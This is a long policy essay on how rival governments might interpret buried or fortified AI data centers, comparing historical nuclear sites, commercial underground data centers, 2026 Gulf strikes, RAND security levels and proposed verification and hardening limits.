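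Better evidence appeared in 2018, when Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Analysts who studied the documents concluded that Iran had first planned the Fordow tunnels in the early 2000s, to make weapons-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. If the analysts are right, the officials in 2009 correctly identified the plant's original purpose. Iran could still have feared an attack while seeking a bomb.

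After the discovery, the IAEA said it had less confidence that Iran had no other undeclared nuclear sites. Burial became less distinctive as Iran moved more of its program underground. The Cipher Brief's *Why Iran’s Nuclear Program Cannot Be Dismantled from the Air* describes a military organization that has hardened, camouflaged and buried facilities as a general policy since the early 2010s. Later tunnels also had a more obvious defensive motive, as at Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran began to expand after the sabotage at Natanz.

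### Kumchang-ri

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had frozen its plutonium program under the Agreed Framework four years earlier, and a hidden reactor would have broken the deal.

The evidence for a nuclear facility at Kumchangni, North Korea, was circumstantial. FAS's *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports of high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard, and an excavation of 400,000 cubic meters, big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. A South Korean opposition politician, Kim Deog-ryong, thought the dam and the wiring proved the site was nuclear. He predicted that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten bombs a year.

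C. Kenneth Quinones, who had run the State Department's North Korea desk, was skeptical. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he pointed out that North Korea put many kinds of facilities underground, as he had seen on his visits. This matches the "national habit" row of the table, in which burial raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%. He urged Washington to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

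North Korea said it used the site to store food, and at first wanted $300 million to let Americans in, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. It eventually accepted food aid instead, and received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The United States insisted the food was purely humanitarian.

A team of 14 Americans entered the North Korean tunnels on May 20, 1999. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team spent two days underground, crossing the complex several times, measuring every tunnel and making video recordings. It found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework.

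The empty tunnels were weak evidence of innocence. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that State Department spokesman James Rubin acknowledged construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would normally arrive. The measurements were more useful because they showed that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. North Korea could still have adapted them with substantial changes, so the Americans came back in May 2000. They found the complex as unfinished and empty as before, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

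The purpose of the tunnels is still unclear. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists Kumchang-ri as one of two places where North Korea probably tests high explosives, which a nuclear weapon needs to compress its core. These tests may be unrelated to the old tunnels.

North Korea was looking for another way to make a bomb in the late 1990s and was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan. When it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010, the centrifuges were in an ordinary building at Yongbyon. American suspicions about North Korea's intentions were therefore largely correct, but the work was not under the mountain at Kumchang-ri, where bombing in 1998 would have destroyed an empty tunnel.

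### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why governments so often misread each other's defenses. In a security dilemma, measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with ordinary life, where people can bar their windows without worrying anyone except burglars. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, whether or not Britain intended to.

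Forts are among the least threatening things a state can build, because they can't cross a border, but Jervis warns that "Hitler as well as Maginot built a line of forts." In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not invade Germany to help them, and would change their policies. The forts therefore made it easier for Germany to threaten its eastern neighbors. A buried AI cluster could be dangerous in the same way, by holding off one rival while its owner prepared to act against others.

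Officials tend to assume, mistakenly, that other countries know they mean no harm, so they misread precautions against them as evidence of hostile plans. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that a nation which felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." He apparently didn't consider that the Soviet Union might sincerely be afraid.

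A government that threatens to sabotage AI projects could easily reason as Acheson did. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such threats as self-defense, and an official who agrees may think that only an aggressor would need a bunker. In the numerical example, this official would assume that 10% of peaceful states bury their projects, even though the threats have raised the figure to 50%. He would then put the chance that the rival intends a breakout at 40% instead of 12%, and might recommend a strike that his own model would rule out at 12%.

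Mistaking aggression for fear can be just as serious as the opposite mistake. Many British leaders in the 1930s believed that misunderstanding and fear had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that German rearmament was defensive. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the additional arms were for. His inference was sound because he considered what Germany had reason to fear as well as what it was building.

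Even historians with access to secret archives disagree about whether fear or ambition caused the First World War. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, notes that both motives can produce the same hostile actions, so behavior alone rarely reveals the motive. Two officials can also interpret the same action differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested costly signals on members of Israel's parliament and found that the signals affected how resolved a state seemed. But leaders varied a lot in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general views of foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A hawk and a dove in the same cabinet might therefore disagree more firmly after seeing the same photograph of a tunnel.

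A rival that knew an owner's intentions could still have reasons to attack. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but an obstacle such as technology or a shift in power keeps them from being safe together. AI may create such a dilemma, because a rival that was sure the owner had no plan for breakout could still worry about what the owner's next government would do with superintelligence, or about the owner losing control of it.

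### Whether an exposed project is reassuring

If burial suggests bad intentions, an owner might try to show good ones by leaving its project exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep their projects "visible and vulnerable" to each other. In the table's first row, exposure cuts the estimated chance of breakout intent from 10% to 5%. Exposure is most reassuring in the third row, where the chance falls to 2% because nearly every state planning breakout would have buried its project. In the last row it provides no reassurance, because a state in a hurry would build above ground anyway.

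An owner that leaves its cluster exposed risks losing it, which gives the exposure some value as a signal of peaceful intentions. But a trailing state may be unable to take that risk. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that reassurance is difficult when defense has the advantage, because every state then adopts defenses whatever its motives, and a peaceful one has to make large concessions to show that it is different. If protecting AI projects became cheap and effective, burial would reveal little about a state's intentions, and forgoing it would be a large concession.

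Exposure is also fairly easy to fake. A state could put a large, unprotected cluster where satellites can see it and do its most sensitive work elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so an inspector who found nothing alarming at the visible site would not know what share of the program it represented. A state could also leave a cluster exposed while its models were unimpressive and strengthen its cyber defenses as soon as the models improved, so current vulnerability is weak evidence about later intentions.

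Rivals may distrust even a sincere gesture because, as Jervis observes, states in a security dilemma suspect that friendly moves are meant to make them lower their guard. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Secretary of State Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Mikhail Gorbachev was more persuasive in December 1988, when he promised to cut 500,000 troops. As part of that cut, he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, the kind of force a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed.

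An owner who leaves a cluster exposed gives up much less than Gorbachev did, because an exposed cluster can train a dangerous model as well as a buried one can. To be as convincing, the owner would have to give up something a breakout requires. It could, for example, accept the mutual veto over chips that Aarne and Petrie discuss, if engineers can make it secure. A state planning a breakout would be very reluctant to agree to that, even if it would willingly leave its buildings above ground.

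## Commercial data centers that look fortified

Companies were putting computers inside mountains long before anyone proposed bombing a data center to stop superintelligence. They also surround ordinary data centers with fences, guards, generators and fuel tanks. An intelligence analyst who treats these features as signs of preparation for war will therefore misjudge many sites whose owners were worried about power cuts or wanted cold water for cooling.

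### What operators protect against

A data center earns money only while it runs, so its operator worries most about losing power or cooling. The operator also worries about fire, floods, storms, cut cables, theft and staff mistakes. Uptime Institute (2021), a company that certifies data centers, attributes more than 70% of downtime to human error.

Operators usually guard against failures by installing more equipment than the computers need. Batteries carry the load until diesel generators start, and spare pumps and chillers take over when others fail. Some operators build their own power plants. According to Brookings, American developers do this to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. From above, however, such a site looks designed to keep running after an enemy has destroyed the grid.

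Large operators also keep spare sites. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that one fire or flood shouldn't reach two of them, though Chan notes that they are all within 100 kilometers of each other. Some operators line rooms with metal to keep out electromagnetic interference, and a few advertise protection against the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear explosion. NeoCloud Asia's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* reproduces sales text for the Norwegian site that lists "natural EMP security" alongside low electricity prices.

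Uptime Institute sorts data centers into four tiers, none of which requires walls that can withstand a bomb. A Tier I site has its own cooling and a backup generator, and Tier II adds spare components. Tier III adds a second path for power and cooling, so staff can shut down any part for maintenance while the computers keep running. A Tier IV site also keeps the computers running through an unexpected failure, and it houses the two paths in separate compartments so one fire can't destroy both.

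Most operators choose Tier III, partly so that technicians don't have to work on live electrical equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. An analyst could easily mistake a second power line, meant to keep electricians safe, for preparation against attack. The lack of a certificate isn't suspicious either. Amazon generally builds to the main Tier III requirement but has chosen not to have its data centers certified, according to AWS's *Uptime Institute Tiers*.

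### Three underground sites

The Chinese internet company Tencent began trial operation of a data center in Gui'an, in the southwestern province of Guizhou, in May 2018. The site has more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels inside a 100-meter-high hill, with five entrances about 15 meters high, and was reportedly built to the highest standards of civil air defense (Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*). Tencent said it would keep its most valuable data there. TechNode's *Tencent to store its most valuable data in Guizhou* (2018) described facial recognition at every entrance and security robots on patrol. According to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), greenery makes the site look like natural caves from a distance, which a foreign analyst might well interpret as camouflage.

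Other features of Gui'an look more commercial than military. The tunnels account for only a sixth of the site's 300,000-server capacity. Guizhou's cool weather and cheap hydroelectricity also attracted Apple and Huawei, which both built above ground. The air defense standard is less unusual than it sounds, because Chinese law requires many new city buildings to have basements that can serve as air raid shelters.

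Lefdal's computers are 700 meters inside a mountain, in a former olivine mine. *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*, a page from 3i Infrastructure, an investor in the site, lists the site's advantages as lower building costs, cheap hydroelectric power and cooling from the fjord. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025) quotes a Lefdal executive who said "we're hidden", meaning that the neighbors don't have to look at a big gray building. He also called the site one of the most secure facilities in the Nordic countries. Everyone underground has to carry a tracking device.

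The same article put the power in use at 80 megawatts. 3i Infrastructure later reported 37 megawatts in operation and 43 under construction, so the higher figure probably included capacity that customers had ordered but Lefdal had not yet built. An analyst who relied on the trade press would have estimated the site's power in use at more than twice the real figure.

Iron Mountain's data center near Boyers, Pennsylvania, occupies part of a former limestone mine about 67 meters underground. The company began in 1951, when a mushroom grower in New York State turned an old iron mine into vaults for businesses that feared nuclear war. It bought the Pennsylvania mine in 1998. Federal employees process retirement papers there, and the mine also stores film and photographs. An underground lake helps cool the servers. Iron Mountain advertises the site's security, efficient cooling and compliance with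 federal rules. The company did originally sell its vaults as protection against war, but their purpose was to preserve customers' records, which gave those customers no help in fighting a war.

None of these sites has nearly enough power for a current frontier training cluster. The table compares them with 1 gigawatt, the planned size of the first phase of the Emirati campus, Stargate UAE.

| Site | Power | Share of 1 gigawatt | How its owner advertises it |
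|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Gui'an (tunnels only) | About 20 MW | 2% | A safe place for Tencent's most valuable data |
| Lefdal Mine | 37 MW | 4% | Cheap, green and secure |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers | Roughly 10 MW | 1% | Secure storage and efficient cooling |

The Tencent figure is an estimate that assumes 50,000 servers drawing 400 watts each, before cooling. Lefdal will grow to about 400 megawatts if its owners complete every phase they have described.

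### What was hit in the Gulf

Iran carried out most of the known attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against it. The drone strikes of March 1 damaged a site in Bahrain and took two of Amazon's three Emirati zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware.

On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the Middle East. Two days later they claimed to have struck Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai*, 2026). The Bahrain claim has better support. A Financial Times source confirmed damage to Amazon's operations there, and Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company after an Iranian attack (Pattanaik, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). In April Amazon lost a second Bahraini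 zone, which took its whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced a missile attack on Amazon's Bahrain site on July 21. They called it retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Iran also said it chose Amazon because the company serves American military intelligence, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent. By that article's count, Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centers by early August, including one in Iran that American forces hit. The article dates the first Bahrain attack to April 30, which must be wrong, because Amazon had reported damage there in early March.

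Amazon could not restore any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports Amazon's explanation that the damage there spread over several zones and exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Spare sites within 100 kilometers of each other work well against accidents, which seldom happen at two of them in the same month, but are much less useful against an enemy that knows where they are and can strike again.

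### How the attacks changed commercial protection

Customers reacted faster than builders could, and without fortifying any buildings. Careem, a ride-hailing company in Dubai, moved its services to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes a more cautious arrangement in which a company runs its main systems on Amazon in the Gulf and keeps an emergency copy with a different provider in Europe.

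Investors and insurers also became more careful. The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its planned Middle East investments. Insurance became much more expensive, and some insurers didn't want the risk. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centers are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that owners can't do much to harden them against bombs and drones.

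Governments seem more willing to try fortifying data centers. The Emirati plan to disperse and partly bury the 5-gigawatt campus is the clearest case, although G42, the state-linked developer, says work is progressing as planned. The Straits Times reported that the first phase, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, will probably go ahead with added protection against air attack. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, adds that Dubai may put parts of its new airport underground, so burial is becoming a general precaution in the Emirates. Brookings warns that such measures are costly and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply.

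Fortified commercial data centers are harder for analysts to distinguish from military projects. Before 2026, missile interceptors beside a data center would have been good evidence of a military project, but foreign investors in the Gulf may soon expect them at commercial sites.

Location is becoming less informative too. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Stargate UAE is outside the base, but the United States has invited companies onto much more sensitive government land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Savannah River in South Carolina, which supplies tritium for nuclear weapons. That October the Air Force offered companies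 leases on five bases. The government wanted to get data centers built quickly by using large plots it already owned, some with good power connections, but a Chinese analyst may see only that an AI cluster is being built beside a nuclear weapons plant.

### From a satellite image to an intelligence estimate

A company might lease part of an old limestone mine, 8 kilometers from an air base, to store records for banks. If it widened an entrance to fit larger server racks, a foreign satellite might photograph trucks carrying rock out of the hillside, and an analyst might mistakenly report a new deep tunnel. Mining records would show that miners cut the halls in the 1950s.

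A month later the analyst sees two power lines, a row of diesel generators and several fuel tanks, and concludes that the site is meant to operate after the grid is destroyed. The engineering drawings would show an ordinary Tier III layout, and the size of the tanks would also suggest a commercial purpose. A 30-megawatt site burns about 180,000 liters of diesel a day, so tanks holding 360,000 liters would last two days, which would cover an outage from a bad storm but not a long war.

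The company then advertises for armed guards and buys metal shielding for one of its rooms. The analyst infers that the company has a military customer, but its contracts would show that a bank asked for the guards and the shielding.

Air defense missiles appear near the air base that spring, and the analyst assumes they protect the mine. Images of other bases would show that the air force sent the same type of missile to all of them in the same month.

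An editor shortens the estimate to one sentence before it reaches a minister, and that sentence describes a fortified military AI facility that will soon be safe from attack. Including the rating of the site's electrical substation would correct this mistake, because 30 megawatts is about 3% of the power of a 1-gigawatt cluster, and a site that small is very unlikely to be training a frontier model.

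The analyst could have judged each clue sensibly but combined them wrongly. Suppose he starts with a 5% chance that the site is strategic, or odds of 1 to 19, and believes that tunnels, backup power and shielded rooms are each twice as common at strategic sites. If he treats the clues as independent, the odds double three times, to 8 to 19, and the chance rises to about 30%. But all three came from one decision, to keep bank records in a mine, so they should count roughly as a single clue, which raises the odds only to 2 to 19, or about 10%. In the closing-window model, a blind strike becomes worthwhile at 25%, a threshold that only the mistaken estimate passes.

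In August 1998 the United States acted on a disputed estimate of this kind when it destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles. The CIA had reported that soil from near the plant contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. American officials at first said they knew of no medicines that the plant sold, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers, which a visit or a customer list would have shown. The Clinton administration stood by its claim, though some American analysts had doubted the evidence.

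### Commercial cover for a strategic purpose

Governments have also hidden fortifications behind real businesses. For three decades the United States kept a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. Its caretakers posed as television repairmen, and conference guests used one of the bunker's halls without knowing that a false wall hid a blast door. A newspaper revealed the bunker in 1992. An analyst who studied the hotel's bookings would not have detected it, because the hotel was a real business.

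A data center needs less disguise, because the same machines can serve a bank and an army. The political scientist Andrew Reddie told CNN, "They don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington had made the Gulf's data centers dual use, serving both civilian and military purposes. Iran's stated reason for attacking Amazon therefore had some basis, though the Pentagon contract doesn't show what the Bahrain data centers were running.

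Renting space in an underground data center could hide a secret project even better. Lefdal, a data center in a mine, builds halls of 10 to 15 megawatts each, and a customer can usually move in about a year after signing. It sets aside a tenth of its capacity for the Norwegian government, and its customers include banks and government agencies, according to Datacenter Forum. A state with algorithms efficient enough to train a leading model on 20 megawatts could rent two halls in a mine like this and avoid any digging that would show up in satellite images.

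Low power is therefore reassuring only while frontier training needs far more of it. If one tenant of the limestone mine were secretly training models for the air force, almost every fact that suggests an ordinary commercial site would still be true, including the old halls, the Tier III layout and the two days of fuel. The customer list would be false or incomplete, and the foreign analyst would have trouble checking it.

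## Telling defensive protection from preparation for breakout

An analyst who is sure a foreign state is fortifying an AI project still has to work out why. Robert Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, because every precaution is suspect if the two look alike. When they look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, states get a warning when a rival prepares to attack, and both sides can agree to ban the offensive preparations.

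Underground construction, guards and encryption don't distinguish a peaceful project from a bid for dominance, because they protect both equally well. The owner's choices about what to protect, how much of it, and when may be more revealing. An owner worried about theft can secure its model weights and leave its training cluster exposed to attack. An owner that expects to spend a year automating AI research while rivals try to stop it also has to keep the cluster running.

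### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five levels of security for AI companies according to the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centers, weights kept only on servers |
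| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Few people with access to weights, sweeps for hidden devices |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strong defenses for networks, buildings, staff and suppliers together |

RAND's security levels measure resistance to theft. They leave out attacks that corrupt a model or stop it from working, so a high level does not mean a cluster would survive a strike. A data center on the surface could meet level 5 and still be destroyed by a missile.

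Level 4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading agency can carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 has to stop the few operations that matter most to that agency. A project that rivals saw as a bid for dominance would surely be a target of those few operations, so a state planning breakout would want level 5. But a peaceful company with the world's best model might be a target of them too.

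Some protections show that an owner is worried about governments. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and its experts thought eight were probably beyond criminals and terrorists but feasible for states. Shielding against spies who read a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions first appears at RAND's security level 4. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data center standards rarely recommend enough of this shielding outside classified sites.

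A developer that worries about attacks by governments may have purely defensive aims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* argues for level 5 security to keep hostile states from manipulating or taking over increasingly autonomous systems. An essay published by IFP, a think tank, proposes a national sprint to reach that level. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes model weights as unusually easy to defend, because they are several terabytes of numbers that nobody can memorize and that are hard to copy out unnoticed.

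Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want security that roughly matches RAND's level 3, well short of level 5. It would defeat well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable states. They object to stronger security mainly because it would make a state less competitive in AI. Reaching level 5 could take years of extreme focus. In most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, many of whom might have to leave, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They also think that a public release of weights that could help terrorists make biological weapons may be much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody could take the weights back.

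They add that trying to keep out superpowers would make sabotage more likely to escalate. That part of the argument depends on rivals treating level 5 as unusual, but it may become common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is already a draft standard for it. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, scheduled talks on levels 3 and 5 at a July workshop on data center security. If governments begin to require level 5 from their AI suppliers, rivals will be able to infer no more about an owner's intentions from it than from a second power line.

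Under the draft standard, the rules for buildings depend on whether the owner wants protection only from theft or also from sabotage. A rival would learn more from that choice than from the security level, because a state planning breakout has to keep its cluster running as well as protect its secrets.

### Six indicators

The assets an owner protects can help indicate whether it is preparing for breakout. Stored weights are the least worrying, since protecting them preserves an existing model and does nothing to create the next one. Protecting services for users is nearly as harmless. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 sites built only for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Their fixed software and one-way data links would make them poor places to do research. A fortified training cluster is more worrying, although the company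 may have fortified it simply because it is the most expensive thing it owns.

An owner could falsely describe a training cluster as a harmless inference site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors might tell the difference. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, the data center's power use rose or fell by tens of megawatts as chips started or stopped together. But an owner could cheaply smooth out these swings, and could hide other signs of training at an extra cost of perhaps 20%. The connections between chips are better evidence. Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, while inference works efficiently on groups of dozens or a few hundred. Inspectors could check that only slow links join the groups, but this would no longer rule out large training runs if better methods made fast links unnecessary.

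**Whom the defenses would stop.** Fences and staff vetting stop most thieves, but building under deep rock makes sense mainly against an enemy with bombs or missiles. It can be purely defensive if the owner already faces such an enemy, as the Emirates do. An owner could hide preparations for breakout by advertising level 3 security while secretly closing the remaining gaps in its software.

It would have more trouble hiding what it did with its staff. A later RAND report explains that the techniques behind AI progress are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Keeping them from a major power might mean isolating the researchers, and outsiders would notice if famous scientists stopped publishing and traveling. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from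 Western journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

A cluster much larger than its declared work requires may be doing undeclared work. Suppose a site can perform 100 units of computing a month and its owner declares 60 units of training. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again, so the chips may perform one and a half times the operations that the owner reports. That would explain 30 of the 40 undeclared units, and the other 10 might be capacity that the owner built ahead of demand. An owner could also avoid suspicion by dividing a large project among several medium-sized sites.

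Hardening that speeds up just as a laboratory's AI systems start to do research on their own looks like preparation for an intelligence recursion, but a responsible company might also speed up its hardening at that point, since several have publicly promised to improve security as their models become more dangerous. A state planning breakout could avoid the coincidence by buying a mine years earlier. Timing is probably the weakest indicator for now, because AI research is advancing so fast that almost any construction will coincide with some breakthrough.

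Owners have ordinary reasons to hide an AI site, since attackers and competitors both benefit from knowing about it. A state could also fake openness by showing a decoy site while hiding the real one, but the real one would have to be small enough to escape detection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, says in its commentary that clusters equivalent to more than 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one a tenth that size. A state is therefore more likely to conceal what a frontier cluster is doing than the cluster itself.

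An owner's willingness to admit inspectors is weak evidence of its intent, because an innocent owner may refuse for fear of spies and a guilty one may show inspectors the wrong code. *Mechanisms to Verify* acknowledges that inspectors could struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips run. If an owner refuses full access, what it offers instead may reveal more than the refusal. An owner that won't show its code but lets inspectors trace the cables between its chips has given up secrecy about how the chips are connected, which a state planning breakout would want to keep.

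### Three invented facilities

| | Emergency vault | Research cavern | Converted mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Copies of weights and a small cluster that serves hospitals | The state's largest training cluster | A cluster for both training and public services |
| Defenses | Level 5 security, 60 meters of rock | Level 5 security, 100 meters of rock, a closed town for researchers | Level 4 security, 70 meters of rock |
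| Power | 15 megawatts | 1.2 gigawatts | 300 megawatts |
| Timing | Replaces an older bunker | Work speeds up when AI starts designing its successors | Work starts after a rival threatens sabotage, shortly before a research advance |
| Secrecy | Announced two years ahead | Denied until a satellite photographed it | Location public, customers secret |
| Inspectors | May check links and software | None | May see power and cooling equipment |

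The emergency vault is clearly defensive, even though it has level 5 security and lies under 60 meters of rock. It is too small to train a frontier model, its chips lack the links needed for such training, and its owner lets outsiders confirm this. The assessment would change if 15 megawatts ever became enough to train a frontier model.

The research cavern is alarming on every indicator. A government might still build it out of fear of falling behind, without wanting to dominate anyone, and photographs could not rule that out. That motive should reassure a rival that mainly fears domination, but one that fears losing control of AI has reason to worry about a secret, automated and unstoppable research program whatever the government intends.

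Two sensible analysts could reach opposite conclusions about the converted mine. Both start with a 10% chance that the owner plans breakout, or odds of 1 to 9. Both think states planning breakout are only 1.2 times as likely as others to bury a cluster when a rival is making threats. The first analyst thinks such states are also three times as likely to build on this scale and twice as likely to build at this time, which raises her estimate to 44%. The second thinks public demand explains most of the size, so he puts the ratio for size at only 1.5, and he thinks the rival's threat fully explains the timing. His estimate is 17%. In the closing-window model, a blind strike becomes worthwhile at 25%, so she would favor a strike before the mine is finished and he would oppose it.

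The analysts agree about what is in the mine but disagree about why owners build such things, so more photographs would not help them. An inspection request that peaceful owners are more likely to accept than owners planning breakout could help. Suppose 80% of peaceful owners would let inspectors verify that only slow links join the groups of chips, but only 20% of states planning breakout would. If the mine's owner agreed, the analysts' estimates of the chance that it is planning breakout would fall to 17% and 5%, and both would advise leaving the mine alone.

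### Limits on hardening

Governments could also restrict hardening itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose formal understandings, modeled on the ABM Treaty, that states will not fortify very large data centers. Barnett and Scher suggest studying an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines.

A ban on all underground computers would close the mines that banks and archives use. Negotiators could instead ban only buried clusters above, say, 100 megawatts. This would rule out the research cavern and the converted mine but spare the emergency vault and, at their present size, the real underground data centers at Gui'an, Lefdal and Boyers. But Lefdal would exceed the limit if its owners completed all their planned phases. Negotiators would also have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing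 needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a job that takes a one-gigawatt cluster today would take about 37 megawatts in three years, which is what Lefdal has in operation now. Each reduction in the limit would affect more commercial sites.

Remote siting is much easier to verify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want large data centers placed far from cities, as many of the superpowers' missile silos were, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The MIRI draft treaty leaves this out, partly because so many data centers are already near cities and partly because its authors expect that states could usually shut one down without much collateral damage.

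Putting a cluster in a remote place makes an attack on it easier to contemplate. If moving the cluster into a desert reduced the rival's loss from striking from 20 to 15 in the closing-window model, a blind strike would become worthwhile at a suspicion of 19% instead of 25%. Remote siting would save lives in each attack but might lead to more attacks. It also doesn't show what the cluster is for.

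Notice before construction would help a rival that currently has to suspect every exposed project of secretly preparing to move underground. The MIRI draft has notice rules for chips but not for tunnels. States would register all but the smallest clusters, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Two weeks is long enough to send observers to watch the move, but too short to resolve a dispute over an underground site. Notice at the start of digging would allow years for talks, but a frightened rival could also use it to estimate when its last chance to attack would come.

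Notice would therefore work better if it came with a right to inspect the finished hall before any chips arrived. An empty hall contains no models or code to steal. Inspectors could estimate the largest cluster it could hold by measuring its floor space, power supply and cable ducts, much as the Americans measured the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. The owner might install more cables later, so the rival would also need cameras or return visits.

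Hardware-based assurances would let rivals monitor or restrict chips they could no longer bomb, but the rivals would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to build that trust. States could review an existing security design, although commercial designers often sacrifice security to release chips quickly. They could develop a new design together and make each side justify every choice, so that neither could easily slip in a hidden weakness. If they could not work together, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two disagreed.

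Factories would need monitoring too, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine about one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a state slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. A single altered device would almost certainly pass, and one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing a secret training cluster than at preventing a leak, though the proposal includes other safeguards.

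For now, these assurances cannot replace visits, so someone has to know where the chips are and be able to reach them. The MIRI draft estimates that chip mechanisms secure enough for distrustful states would take two to five years to develop, and it reports no known significant progress by late 2025. Scher and colleagues add that an owner could defeat remote checks by not updating its chips' firmware.

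### When inspection helps an attacker

Each of these limits requires a state to reveal something about its projects. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this often prevents agreement. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but "not so much as to threaten its security" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). If one side needs more information than the other can safely give, both may choose an arms race even though a verified limit would leave them better off.

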